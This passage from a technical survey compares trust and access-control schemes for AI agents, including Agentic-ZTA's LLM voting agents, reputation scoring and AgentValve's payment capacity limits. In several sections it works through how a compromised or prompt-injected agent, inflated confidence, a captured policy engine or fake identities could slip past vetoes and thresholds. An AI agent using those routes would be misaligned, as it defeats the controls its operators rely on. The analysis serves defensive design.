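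Nguyen and Husain compare ATI with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which already combines cryptographic identity with a behavioural trust score from 0 to 1000, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*. Nguyen and Husain report that Microsoft has not yet published figures on how many attacks the toolkit's enforcement stops, so there is no comparable evidence that the score helps.

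ATI could use its revocation list to account for past conduct. An organisation could revoke any agent whose record becomes bad enough, and that agent would then fail the certificate check. Newcomers would still pass, because nobody has had a reason to revoke them. This would avoid the cold start problem, but it would also give a dishonest newcomer at least one chance to do harm.

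## Agentic-ZTA: vetoes first, then a weighted score

ATI computes no score and refuses a request if any check fails. Other access control systems add up their evidence instead. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) covers both approaches. "Zero trust" means that the system doesn't trust a request just because it comes from inside an organisation's network, so it must evaluate every request. NIST calls the procedure that grants or refuses access a trust algorithm and distinguishes two kinds.

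A criteria-based algorithm applies the conjunctive rule to criteria that the organisation has set for the resource. A score-based algorithm applies the weighted rule, using weights and a threshold that the organisation chooses. A low score can also reduce access, for example by allowing a file to be read but not changed.

Either kind can reflect the value at risk, because the organisation sets criteria or thresholds separately for each resource. NIST warns that these settings need testing and expects a new system to refuse some legitimate requests until administrators tune it.

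A trust algorithm may also consider the requester's recent behaviour. In one example, the algorithm raises an alert when an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day opens more than 100. This record of conduct comes from the organisation's own logs, not from other people's reports.

NIST's zero trust publication covers users, devices and software in general. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project on identity standards for AI agents. ExecutiveGov reports that the paper lists the zero trust publication among the guidance the project could draw on. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) lets language-model agents make the access decision. Its system applies a criteria-based algorithm first, then a score-based one.

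### The algorithm

An orchestrating agent called the policy engine receives each request and consults specialised agents. Three core agents examine identity, certificates and signs of an attack. Five supporting agents examine data access rules, the state of the device, regulatory compliance, activity logs and security alerts. Each agent looks up the relevant policies and returns three values: a recommendation d, where 1 means refuse, a trust score s from 0 to 1, and its confidence c in its assessment, also from 0 to 1.

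The algorithm then has five steps:

1. Ask the core agents. If none of them replies, refuse.
2. If any core agent that replied recommends refusal, refuse.
3. Otherwise, ask the supporting agents.
4. Compute T = Σcᵢsᵢ / Σcᵢ over all the core and supporting agents that replied.
5. Allow the request if T ≥ τ, the threshold for the part of the network, or zone, that holds the resource. Otherwise refuse.

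Roy and colleagues use thresholds of 0.70 for a low-sensitivity zone and 0.85 for a high-sensitivity one, without explaining how they chose them. No average can overturn a refusal from the core agents. The supporting agents have no veto, so if one recommends refusal, the algorithm ignores the recommendation and uses only that agent's score and confidence.

Missing replies from core agents stop a request only if none of the core agents reply. If the certificate agent crashes but the identity agent replies, the algorithm continues without the certificate check. A Runtime Assurance Contract would treat the missing result as unknown and stop. The policy engine can also skip a core agent, and in both published examples it consults only two of the three.

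Evidence about past conduct enters mainly through the agents that read logs and alerts, so it affects only the average. Under the sample prompt, the log agent gives a low score for suspicious activity and a high score otherwise. An agent being evaluated with an empty log would therefore presumably score high. This solves the cold start problem but also rewards whitewashing, in which an agent sheds a bad record by taking a new identity.

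### One request with numbers

The test system simulates a military coalition's network of drones, sensors and command posts. In the first example, a drone asks to write to a shared data store in a classified zone with a threshold of 0.85. The policy engine consults two core agents and two supporting ones:

| Agent | Role | Recommendation | Trust score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Core | Allow | 1.0 | 0.95 |
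| Threat detection | Core | Allow | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Device state | Supporting | Allow | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Data access policy | Supporting | Allow | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Neither core agent refuses, so the algorithm computes

T = (0.95 × 1 + 0.70 × 1 + 0.70 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.70 + 0.95) = 3.30 / 3.30 = 1.0

and allows the request.

Since all four trust scores are 1, T would be 1 at any level of confidence. Even if every agent reported a confidence of 0.05, the drone would get in. The formula gives less weight to an agent that is less sure than the others, but doubt that all of them share doesn't lower T.

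Changing the supporting agents' scores and keeping everything else the same shows how the average handles disagreement:

| Change | T | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device agent scores 0 | 0.79 | Allow | Refuse |
| Data access agent scores 0 | 0.71 | Allow | Refuse |
| Both score 0 | 0.50 | Refuse | Refuse |

In the second row, the data access agent gives the drone no trust, with a confidence of 0.95, yet the drone still gets into the low-sensitivity zone. In the classified zone, either supporting agent can cause a refusal on its own, although Roy and colleagues say supporting agents can't.

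Besanson's condition for weighted sums implies that a supporting agent that scores 0 always blocks the request if it holds more than 1 − τ of the total confidence. At a threshold of 0.85, its share must exceed 15 per cent, and the device agent has 21 per cent here. If all eight specialised agents replied with equal confidence, each would have only 12.5 per cent and no supporting agent could block the request alone. Whether a supporting agent can block a request alone can therefore depend on how many others the policy engine consults.

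The algorithm also counts the core agents twice, first as vetoes and then in T. They must recommend access before it computes T, so their scores will usually be high, and in this example they carry half the weight. If T included only the supporting agents, a score of 0 from the device agent would lower T to 0.58, and a score of 0 from the data access agent would lower it to 0.42. Both zones would then refuse the drone in every row of the table.

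The second example shows why the veto matters. A drone presents a copied certificate that is already in use in another session. The certificate agent allows the request with a score of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.85, because the certificate is properly signed and hasn't expired. The identity agent detects the other session and recommends refusal, with a score of 0 and a confidence of 0.60. The algorithm then refuses the request without consulting the agents for logs and alerts.

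Suppose the algorithm had no veto, and those two agents had also missed the copy, each with a score of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.85. T would then be 2.55 / 3.15 = 0.81, high enough for any zone with a threshold of 0.70. The veto would prevent this as long as the identity agent replied.

### Is stated confidence a good weight?

Weighting by confidence helps only if agents are less confident when they are more likely to be wrong, and language models often aren't. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not their answers were correct. If all the agents did this, their weights would be nearly equal and T would be close to a plain average.

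*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise found that confidence was largely independent of accuracy. Models also trusted an answer more when it was their own than when it came from a user. This is a drawback for Agentic-ZTA because every agent rates its own assessment.

A model's confidence can carry some information about whether its answers are correct. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a majority vote among a model's answers with a vote weighted by confidence. Weighting changed average accuracy by +1.5, +0.4 and −0.8 percentage points for models trained by three methods. The best result came from a method that trains models to be more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. Good calibration on average does not guarantee that weighting will help, because a model may still fail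 to rank its answers to the same question correctly.

Roy and colleagues don't report whether the agents' confidence was related to their accuracy. Of the sample prompts, only the identity agent's includes a request for a confidence value. The appendix also gives different confidence values for the copied certificate than the main text does, 0.75 for the certificate agent and 0.80 for the identity agent, which makes the agent that was right the more confident of the two. The figures may come from separate runs, in which case the same request can produce quite different weights.

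One remedy is to correct the confidence before using it. *MARGIN* (2026) multiplies each model's stated confidence by a calibration factor and uses the result as its voting weight. An organisation could do something similar by recording how often each agent is right when it claims, say, 95 per cent confidence. But this record, like a rating, would count undetected attacks as successes.

### The test on 160 requests

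Roy and colleagues generated 160 requests, half of which the system should allow and half of which it should refuse. The faults in the second half include failed logins, duplicate sessions, low clearance and outdated software. The main results treat a refusal as the positive outcome:

- Accuracy was 95.0 per cent, so the system decided 152 of the 160 requests correctly.
- Precision was 93.9 per cent, which is the share of refused requests that deserved refusal.
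- Recall was 96.3 per cent, the share of bad requests that the system refused. It admitted 3 of the 80.

It also refused 5 of the 80 good requests, or 6.25 per cent. The paper's table of outcomes lists 75 correct refusals and 77 correct admissions, but the even split of good and bad requests and the headline figures imply 77 correct refusals and 75 correct admissions. The two numbers were probably swapped, and the difference is too small to matter.

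The small sample matters more, because with 80 requests of each kind, the results are compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 1 to 11 per cent and a false refusal rate of roughly 2 to 14 per cent. Even these ranges assume that the requests are independent, but the 80 good ones all share the same main characteristics.

Roy and colleagues' baseline, a program with the same policies written as ordinary if-then rules, did better and decided all 160 requests correctly. That isn't surprising, because each request has fields that show whether the certificate is valid, the software is current and so on, and a rule only has to check them. In the copied-certificate example, the gateway had even attached the label "credential cloning suspected" before the certificate agent allowed the request.

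Roy and colleagues acknowledge the baseline's perfect score but argue that agents have other advantages, because they can explain their decisions, assess attacks that no rule anticipates, and follow a new policy as soon as somebody adds it to their documents. The 160 requests don't test the last two claims, because existing rules cover every fault. A separate test modestly supports the last claim. Across seven queries, the policy search ranked the right rule first six times and second once, but there were only seven rules to search.

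Roy and colleagues did not run an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. They could have compared the full algorithm with the vetoes alone, the average alone, or an average with equal weights. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from the 95.0 per cent figure whether the supporting agents improved any decision. The paper mentions a request that was refused because of its score alone, but it doesn't give the numbers for that request or compare results at different thresholds.

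Agentic-ZTA was also much slower than the if-then program, taking about 46 seconds on the copied certificate compared with 0.7 milliseconds. The approved drone waited 134 seconds because its request needed both stages, so an early veto saves time.

These times come from a computer without a graphics processor, and better hardware would probably reduce them considerably. On the test machine, the system handled 0.5 to 0.6 requests a minute. It is also supposed to recheck each open session every ten minutes, so at that speed it could keep up with five or six sessions and would have no capacity left for new requests.

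### When hostile requests are rare

Half of the test requests deserved refusal, but in most networks the share would be far lower. If the system still refused 96.25 per cent of hostile requests and 6.25 per cent of honest ones, it would produce these results per 10,000 requests:

| Hostile share | Hostile refused | Hostile admitted | Honest refused | Refusals that are correct | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
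| 50% | 4,812 | 188 | 312 | 93.9% | 0.06 |
| 5% | 481 | 19 | 594 | 44.8% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 96 | 4 | 619 | 13.5% | 6.4 |
| 0.1% | 10 | Fewer than 1 | 624 | 1.5% | 65 |

At a hostile share of 0.1 per cent, 10 of 10,000 requests are hostile and 9,990 are honest. The system refuses 10 × 0.9625 = 9.6 of the hostile requests and 9,990 × 0.0625 = 624 of the honest ones, so more than 98 per cent of the roughly 634 refused requests are honest. Accuracy would still be 93.8 per cent, but admitting everybody would score 99.9 per cent, so accuracy is a poor measure of the system's usefulness here.

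The last column gives the value of L above which using the system is better than admitting everyone. As in the payment example, L is the loss from admitting a hostile request relative to the gain from admitting an honest one. At a hostile share of 0.1 per cent, L must exceed 624 / 9.6, or about 65. L may well be that high for a military command server, but it wouldn't be for a public price list.

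A false refusal may also affect more than the refused request. After a refusal, the policy engine can revoke the requester's certificate and isolate its session. An honest drone could then lose access to everything else it needs until somebody restores its certificate.

### Can a compromised agent only deny service?

Roy and colleagues claim that a compromised agent "can at worst result in a denial of service", because any core agent can refuse a request and access requires agreement among several agents. One agent indeed can't override another core agent's veto. But the algorithm requires only that no core agent object and that the average score be high enough, not that all the agents agree. A single agent can therefore be decisive if it is the only one able to see a problem.

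The experiments include no compromised agents, and Roy and colleagues say they haven't tested attacks such as prompt injection. The rest of this section therefore analyzes the algorithm.

Suppose an attacker compromises the identity agent in the copied-certificate example and makes it recommend access with a score of 1. The certificate agent already allows the request, so nothing triggers a veto. If the agents for logs and alerts miss the copy, T is 1.0. If one of them notices it and scores the request 0, T is still 0.75 when all four agents are equally confident, which is enough for the low-sensitivity zone.

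The experiments contain honest mistakes of this kind. The certificate agent made one, and the identity agent caught it. In the main test, the three bad requests that got in must have passed every core agent that replied, because a refusal from any of them would have been final. Roy and colleagues don't say which agents were responsible.

A compromised supporting agent can also turn a refusal into an admission. When the data access agent scored the drone 0 in the first example, T was 0.71 and the drone could not enter the classified zone. If an attacker makes that agent report 1 instead, T returns to 1.0 and the drone gets in.

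Sometimes the agent only has to exaggerate its confidence. Suppose the device agent is worried and gives a score of 0.3 with a confidence of 0.70, while the data access agent gives 1.0 but should have a confidence of only 0.40. The two core agents reply as before. Then

T = (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.21 + 0.40) / 2.75 = 0.82,

and the classified zone refuses. If the data access agent claims a confidence of 1.0, T becomes 2.86 / 3.35 = 0.85, just above the threshold, and the zone allows the request. The agent didn't change its assessment of the drone. The experiments don't test this case either, whether the exaggeration comes from an attacker or from ordinary overconfidence.

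Errors that the agents share are harder to contain, because they can remove several vetoes at once. All the agents run on one copy of Llama 3.1, with different instructions and policy documents, so a hidden instruction or a wording in the request that fools one agent may also fool the others that read it.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often agents fail together in 18,000 tasks where one agent hands work to another. With the same model in both roles, both agents failed in 90.0 per cent of the cases where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different vendor did not reduce it significantly further. The agents in Agentic-ZTA check different things, so their failures could overlap in far fewer than 90 per cent of cases.

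Using several models would probably help, though it wouldn't make the agents independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same developer or shared an architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that mixing models within a group did not remove the risk of correlated errors. Roy and colleagues ran every test on the shared model, so their results include any errors it caused but can't show how many of those errors separate models would have avoided.

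Their claim also leaves out the policy engine, which decides whom to ask and acts on the answer. An attacker who controls it can bypass the other agents' vetoes. NIST warned in 2020 that a compromised decision component could grant access that the rules forbid, and that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing so.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, put the general problem in a formula. If the component that combines the agents' answers fails with probability v, and the agents would jointly produce a wrong result with probability p, then the whole system fails with probability

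v + (1 − v) × p.

Adding agents can reduce p, but the total never falls below v. In the paper's test, three models extracted hazard warnings from web pages about chemicals, and a program took a majority vote. By the paper's calculation, the group would lose most of its advantage over the second-best model if the voting program failed 5 per cent of the time.

For Agentic-ZTA, v depends on how much of the policy engine is a language model. Roy and colleagues describe the calculation of T as deterministic, but their sample prompt tells the model to apply the algorithm itself. Ordinary code could enforce the vetoes and do the arithmetic, as it does in ATI. It could also check the certificates and sessions, since the if-then program made no mistakes on them. The language models would then assess only the evidence that fixed rules can't handle.

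## AgentReputation: weighting past work by how it was checked

Agentic-ZTA weights each assessment by the confidence that the assessing agent claims. *AgentReputation* proposes weighting an agent's past work by how thoroughly somebody checked it, which is a firmer basis than claimed confidence. This makes verification part of the reputation score, whereas most of the systems discussed so far kept reputation and verification separate until the decision.

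### From a checked job to a decision

The framework is meant for marketplaces where agents debug, patch and audit software. After each job, a verifier checks the result and the system stores a record with seven fields:

⟨agent, task, regime, outcome, strength, timestamp, integrity⟩

The regime records which properties the verifier checked, how, and what counted as success. Strength ranks the method by how much it reveals and how hard it is to cheat. In the paper's example, static analysis, which examines code without running it, ranks lowest. Automated tests rank above it, and an expert's attempt to break the code ranks above both. The integrity field records later disputes, reversals and penalties. Almost none of the feedback in ERC-8004 comes with evidence of this kind.

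Each agent has a separate reputation card for each type of work, so hundreds of good reports for translating restaurant menus would not help a translator get confidential customs files to translate. Within a card, recent jobs and jobs that were strongly checked count for more, and an integrity violation lowers the score.

A policy engine uses the card to decide which agent gets a job, which data and tools it may use, how much collateral it must post and how closely to check the result. An agent with little track record may therefore get the job with less access or stricter checking.

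The system would store the records outside the blockchain and put only their cryptographic fingerprints on it. Signatures alone would show who wrote an entry, but the operator of a signed log could still delete entries selectively.

All of this is only a proposal. *AgentReputation* gives no formula for the score and reports no prototype, simulation or measurement. Its only illustration is an invented scenario.

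### Two candidates for a security audit

In the scenario, a client needs an audit of a financial program that handles $10 million in assets, and it wants experts to review the audit. Two agents apply:

| | Agent α | Agent β |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging jobs | 500, with 92% successful | 50, with 88% successful |
| Security audits | 10, checked by automated scanners | 30, with 85% successful, checked by experts |

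A single overall score would probably favour α. The policy engine ignores the debugging jobs and ranks β higher because experts checked β's audits. The engine can reject α or require more collateral from it.

Preferring β is sensible, but it does not follow from the weights. *AgentReputation* only ranks the checks, and a weighted score needs to know how much more one check is worth than another. The beta reputation formula can show the difference this makes. According to Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues, in *Combining Direct Trust and Indirect Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, most trust systems use it to learn from an agent's own dealings with a partner. After p successes and n failures, the partner's score is

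(p + 1) / (p + n + 2).

Suppose all ten of α's audits succeeded, and β had 26 successes and 4 failures, close to the 85 per cent in the scenario. β scores 27/32 = 0.84. If a scanned audit counts as much as a reviewed one, α scores 11/12 = 0.92 and wins. If it counts a fifth as much, α has the equivalent of two successes, scores 3/4 = 0.75 and loses. The two agents tie when a scanned audit counts 0.44 times as much as a reviewed one, so ranking scans below reviews isn't enough to determine which agent wins.

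The policy engine avoids this problem if it admits only agents with expert-reviewed security work. The weighted score then ranks only those agents. But if α can post more collateral instead, it can be admitted without that evidence. The paper allows both policies and doesn't say when each applies.

Weighting by strength also discounts failures. If α had failed all ten scans, they would count as only two failures at a weight of one fifth, giving a score of 0.25 instead of 0.08 at full weight. But an agent that fails an easy check is probably worse than one that fails a hard check, so a designer may want different weights for passes and failures.

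The paper lists how to measure a check's strength among its open problems and suggests studying how well each type of check holds up when agents face it repeatedly. Agents may learn to pass familiar tests without becoming competent, and a verifier may collude with the agent it checks. Freshly generated tests and randomly assigned verifiers could help. Honest verifiers also make mistakes, so the paper calls for the score to reflect how reliable each one has been. That would require adding an eighth field to the record, because none of the existing seven names the verifier.

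### A credential as a starting value

A new agent's card is empty. *AgentReputation* suggests that newcomers could post more collateral, start with sandboxed jobs or complete demonstration tasks. A credential can also help by supplying the card's first entries.

The beta formula already gives every agent one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which is why a newcomer starts at 0.50. A credential can replace these with better numbers. With g imaginary successes and b imaginary failures, the score becomes

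(g + p) / (g + b + p + n).

Suppose an agent with a valid attestation starts with 8 successes and 2 failures, a score of 0.80. If it then completes two real jobs and fails eight, its score falls to (8 + 2) / (10 + 10) = 0.50. An unattested agent with the same ten jobs scores (1 + 2) / (2 + 10) = 0.25. The attestation solves the cold start problem, but it also lets an agent that failed eight of its ten jobs score the same as an unattested newcomer.

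How long it hides them depends on the number of imaginary jobs behind the starting score:

| Imaginary successes and failures | Starting score | After one failure | After 2 successes and 8 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (no attestation) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

A designer can therefore give newcomers the same head start while concealing much less. But the score then reacts sharply to a single bad job, so one unfair complaint could halve an honest translator's score.

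A relying agent should also look at the success and failure counts behind the score. Parhizkar and colleagues note that many systems store these counts separately because the same score can come from very different amounts of evidence. Here, a score of 0.50 could belong to an unknown agent or to one that has failed eight customers.

Hauke, Volk and colleagues, in *Integrating Indicators of Trustworthiness into Reputation-based Trust Models*, make the case for certificates as starting values in online services. Let f be the score a customer gives any unknown provider, i the customer's trust in the certificate's issuer, and q the quality that the certificate vouches for. The starting score is

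s = max(f, min(i, q)).

A certificate for a quality of 0.95 is thus worth only 0.70 if the customer trusts the issuer at 0.70. As the customer gains experience, the score moves from s towards t, the share of its dealings with the provider that went well:

score = c × t + (1 − c) × s.

The certainty c starts at 0 and, in the paper's example, reaches 1 after ten dealings. From then on the certificate has no influence, so an agent with two successes in ten would score 0.20 with or without it. Each failure also counts against the issuer, which lowers the value of a careless issuer's other certificates.

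They tested the idea in a simulation with 250 customers and 15 providers of varying quality. In round 300 of 800, they added a provider that succeeded 95 per cent of the time. With certificates, the customers' average gain then rose considerably because they chose the newcomer based on its certificate. But every issuer in the simulation was honest and understated quality by 0.1, so the result shows the benefit of accurate certificates, not the harm from false ones such as Fox Tempest's.

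Hauke and colleagues concede that raising the starting score, from 0.50 to 0.95 in one of their examples, gives a malicious provider considerably more room to exploit it. A customer who weighs expected gains against expected losses can accept a loss of up to score / (1 − score) times the gain, which is 1 times the gain at 0.50 and 19 times at 0.95. With $50 to gain from a good translation, the import firm's limit would rise from $50 to $950, so it would pay a certified stranger the $400 advance.

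If the stranger disappears with the money, its score falls to about 0.61 under their formula and the limit drops to about $78. The firm won't pay the same agent twice, but other firms that haven't heard about the fraud might each pay it once. Hauke and colleagues propose insurance as a remedy, such as a credit card company that refunds the customer.

They also cite research suggesting that a certificate from a lax issuer can be a sign that its holder is untrustworthy. Their formula can't account for this, because the maximum prevents any certificate from lowering the starting score.

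### One audit counted twice

Suppose the import firm requires a rating of at least 0.75 and a valid attestation, and the directory starts attested agents at 8 successes and 2 failures. An attested newcomer then has a rating of 0.80 and passes both tests before doing any work. Because both signals come from the same attestation, the rule for newcomers is verification alone, as it was in the payment example when every malicious agent that passed verification also had a good rating.

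Once the firm requires the attestation, every agent it considers has the same bonus, so the bonus also can't help it choose between them. It only makes the pass mark for the rating easier to reach. The firm would do better to calculate the rating from completed jobs and use the attestation only as a requirement. Newcomers would then start at 0.50 and fail, so if the firm wants to hire them, it could openly rely on verification alone for small advances.

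The scenario in *AgentReputation* uses β's 30 expert reviews to admit β, to rank it above α and to require less collateral from it. Using the same evidence for several decisions is reasonable, but these are not three separate safeguards, because all three would fail if β had colluded with its reviewers.

*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) gives a formal test for double counting. Two observations are independent if learning the result of one does not change the probability of the other. If they are not independent, adding up their evidence counts some of it twice. Independent observations can come from the same source, such as one sensor at different times. So an expert's review of last month's job and today's attestation may both count, but two copies of one audit count only once.

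Their method, evidence-based subjective logic, records how much evidence supports a claim (p) and how much contradicts it (n). It converts these amounts into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1:

(p, n, 2) / (p + n + 2).

Eight good jobs and two bad ones give a belief of 0.67, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.17. One combines independent evidence by adding the amounts.

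Evidence often comes from a source who may be unreliable. In the paper's example, Alice has a belief of 0.6 in Bob as a source. Bob tests whether chocolate has medicinal qualities and finds 6 units of evidence for and 12 against on Monday, then about 3.3 for and 1.3 against on Tuesday. Older subjective logic discounts his conclusions by multiplying his belief and disbelief by 0.6. Alice's uncertainty is 0.345 if she discounts each day's results before combining them, but 0.449 if she combines the same results first. Discounting first makes her too certain because it counts her opinion of Bob as evidence twice.

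Škorić and colleagues multiply the amounts of evidence instead. If Alice accepts 60 per cent of Bob's evidence, she ends up with 5.6 units for and 8 against, whichever step comes first. Her opinion of Bob determines how much of his evidence she keeps but adds no further evidence. A relying agent could treat a scanner the same way and keep, say, a fifth of the evidence from each scan.

If two directories pass on the same audit, adding their reports under this rule counts it twice, because the rule doesn't identify reports of the same event. The records in AgentReputation could help, because a relying agent can match the agent, task and time of each check and remove duplicates, which it can't do with two finished scores. Škorić and colleagues did not test their method against Sybil attacks or self-promotion.

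### When direct experience makes choices worse

Even honest, independent evidence can do harm if it gets too much weight. Parhizkar and colleagues simulated an agent that repeatedly chose one of ten partners, using its own experience, reports from ten advisers, or both. Together, the advisers had already had 1,000 dealings with the partners, while the agent started with none. The researchers varied the share of dishonest advisers from 20 to 80 per cent and tried 14 patterns of dishonesty. They ran each setting 100 times, ending each run when the agent had 500 successful dealings.

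Using only its own experience, the agent failed in 23.2 per cent of its dealings. The table shows some results for ITEA, the best of four methods for learning which advisers to believe:

| Dishonest advisers | Advice only | Plain average of advice and experience | Advice fades as experience grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% overrate about half of the partners | 14.1% | 15.5% | 14.7% |
| 80% start lying after 100 dealings | 49.4% | 14.8% | 14.4% |
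| 80% give good partners the worst possible rating | 55.1% | 29.9% | 50.6% |

In the first row, adding direct experience as a plain average made the agent's choices significantly worse. For this type of dishonesty, averaging significantly harmed results in 7 of 16 comparisons and helped in 1, probably because a short record is mostly luck. After one success, the beta formula scores a partner at 0.67 and an untried one at 0.50, so the average favours whichever partner happened to do well first, even though the advisers already have better information.

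However, the harm in the first row was small, at 1.4 percentage points. In the second row, the same average reduced failures by almost 35 points, because the agent could still draw on its own experience when advisers it had learned to believe began to lie. A designer who doesn't know how advisers will behave has good reason to accept the small loss.

Fading advice was the best method overall. After k dealings with a partner, it weights the advice about that partner by e^(−0.1k), which is 37 per cent after ten dealings and 5 per cent after thirty. It failed badly in the third row, where the agent would have done better to ignore the advisers altogether. The weight falls only for partners the agent has tried, so the agent probably never dealt with the good partners it had been lied to about and kept believing the lies.

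These partners' reliability never changed during a run, so old advice would be less useful than in the simulations if an operator replaced an agent's model. Neither signal was a technical check, so the results concern how to weight a second source of evidence and don't test whether attestations help.

### Scores that a relying agent can recalculate

A relying agent needs the evidence behind a score to remove duplicates or change the weights. *From Specification to Deployment* (Kroehl, 2026) describes MolTrust, a registry that Kroehl's company has operated since March 2026. When two agents complete a deal, both sign a record of the participants, time, and outcome. MolTrust publishes fingerprints of these records on a blockchain. A relying agent that has a record can check both signatures and confirm that nobody has altered it since.

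The registry also calculates a trust score from 0 to 100 and publishes the main parts of the formula. Direct endorsements from other agents have a weight of 0.6. An endorsement counts for more if the endorser has a high score, and its value halves every 90 days. The endorsers' own endorsements have a weight of 0.3, and a smaller bonus rewards endorsements from different fields of business. Signed records of deals add at most 10 points. Most of the score therefore depends on opinions, even though the signed records are easier to check.

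The registry also shows no score until an agent has three different endorsers. If the agent's endorsements come from fewer than three fields, a 200-point penalty reduces its score to zero.

MolTrust also penalizes an agent if its endorsers are too similar to another agent's. It divides the number of endorsers the two agents share by the total number of distinct endorsers they have, and applies the penalty if the result exceeds 0.8. Two agents with ten endorsers each exceed the limit if they share nine (9/11 = 0.82) but not if they share eight (8/12 = 0.67). Someone who runs a group of fake endorsers can read the published limit and stay below it. Kroehl calls these defences lightweight heuristics and says that tests against attackers at scale are still to come.

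With the full formula and every input, a relying agent could repeat the calculation and catch a registry that had changed a result. The blockchain holds only fingerprints of the records, so somebody has to supply the records themselves. If they leave out an unfavourable one, the relying agent may not notice.

A correct calculation also doesn't show that the inputs are genuine. Two signatures prove that the holders of two keys agree on what happened, but one owner can hold both keys. MolTrust also imports scores from other systems, at 0.3 times the weight of its own, and these scores may include deals already in its records.

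The relying agent still has to judge how much weight to give the evidence and what score is high enough for the risk. Kroehl's protocol standardises what the records contain and lets others weight them differently. An agent's authorization can set a minimum score for the parties the agent deals with, but whoever issues the authorization has to choose it.

The agents MolTrust set up at launch have starting scores between 60 and 85, and no penalty can push their scores below these values. This minimum is permanent, whereas Hauke and colleagues' certificates lose their influence after ten dealings. If the agent that started at 85 turned malicious, a relying agent that recalculated its score would still get at least 85.

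## AgentValve: a spending limit in place of a yes or no

Even an accurate MolTrust score would not limit what the import firm can lose. A purchasing agent that pays anyone who scores 80 or more will send a translator $50 or $50,000 on the same evidence. If it pays more to agents with higher scores, false scores become more valuable, and a false score on ERC-8004 costs a few cents. To address this problem, *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) proposes a payment system that expresses trust as an amount of money. The system calculates how much one agent may pay another and refuses any payment above that limit.

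### How a payment gets through

Capacity is the sum of money that one agent's trust in another can support at any one time. Suppose the import firm has never dealt with the translator, but its shipping agent and its customs broker have:

| From | To | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Import firm | Shipping agent | $500 |
| Import firm | Customs broker | $300 |
| Shipping agent | Translator | $200 |
| Customs broker | Translator | $100 |

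A payment needs a chain of capacities from the payer to the receiver, and it can use several chains at once. The smallest capacity on a chain limits the whole chain, so the one through the shipping agent supports $200 and the one through the broker $100. The firm can therefore pay the translator up to $300. The system would refuse the $400 advance but allow one of $250, in these steps:

1. A program outside the blockchain looks for a route. It finds $200 through the shipping agent and $50 through the broker.
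2. A smart contract checks that the firm controls the paying agent and has the money, that the route exists, and that every link on it has enough free capacity.
3. In a single step, the contract pays the translator and reserves the capacity on the route, so that no other payment can use it.
4. The firm judges the job. A good verdict frees the reserved capacity and adds a direct link of $250 from the firm to the translator. A neutral verdict only frees the capacity, and a bad one destroys it.
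5. If the firm gives no verdict before a deadline, the contract treats the verdict as neutral.

The shipping agent and the broker neither handle the money nor cover any loss. But if the translator cheats and the firm complains, the shipping agent's capacity for the translator falls to zero and the broker's to $50. The firm's capacity for the shipping agent also falls, from $500 to $300, so the firm relies less on an agent that misplaced its trust.

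If the translator's owner registers 1,000 more agents and gives each a capacity of $1 million, every chain from the firm to any of them still has to cross the shipping agent's $200 link or the broker's $100 link. The firm can therefore have at most $300 at risk with the whole group. The new agents can't raise that limit by praising one another, because capacity from an honest agent grows only when that agent approves a job it has paid for.

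The first capacity in the network comes from trust roots, which are agents assumed to be honest. A new seller pays a fee that it can't recover, and a trust root gives it capacity equal to the fee. An attacker who wants another $300 of capacity this way has to pay $300 in fees, whether they register one agent or a thousand.

Each payment has to satisfy

payer authorised ∧ route valid ∧ amount ≤ free capacity.

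The rule requires all three conditions to hold. Two are technical checks, and the third is a reputation expressed in dollars. If an advance fails the third condition, the firm can offer a smaller one, an option that the gates in ATI don't provide. None of the conditions depends on the translator's software, so the translator keeps its capacity even if its operator replaces the model.

### The bound and its assumptions

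Let H be the honest agents and A all the agents an attacker controls. *AgentValve* proves that at any time

money at risk ≤ total capacity of the links from H to A.

In the example, the right-hand side is $300. The bound holds because every payment from an honest agent to one of the attacker's must cross at least one link from H to A, and it reserves at least its own value there. No other payment can use that capacity until the payer gives a verdict or the deadline passes. The payments still awaiting a verdict, plus any further ones the system could allow, therefore can't exceed the total capacity of those links. Fake identities don't raise this total because they add links only inside A.

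The proof assumes that the trust roots are honest, the blockchain works, all capacity is in one currency, and honest clients give their verdicts before the deadline. Nobody can calculate the total in advance, because nobody knows which agents belong to A. The firm can be sure only of a cruder limit: its ordinary payments can't exceed the $800 of capacity on its own outgoing links.

The bound also limits only the amount at risk at any one time, not total losses over time. If the firm doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the neutral verdict frees the capacity and the translator can take another $300. After four such frauds the firm has lost $1,200, although it never had more than $300 at risk at once. A later deadline would give victims more time to notice, but it would also lock up honest agents' capacity for longer. A malicious buyer could keep that capacity locked up by repeatedly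 reserving a route and letting the deadline pass.

### What the tests measured

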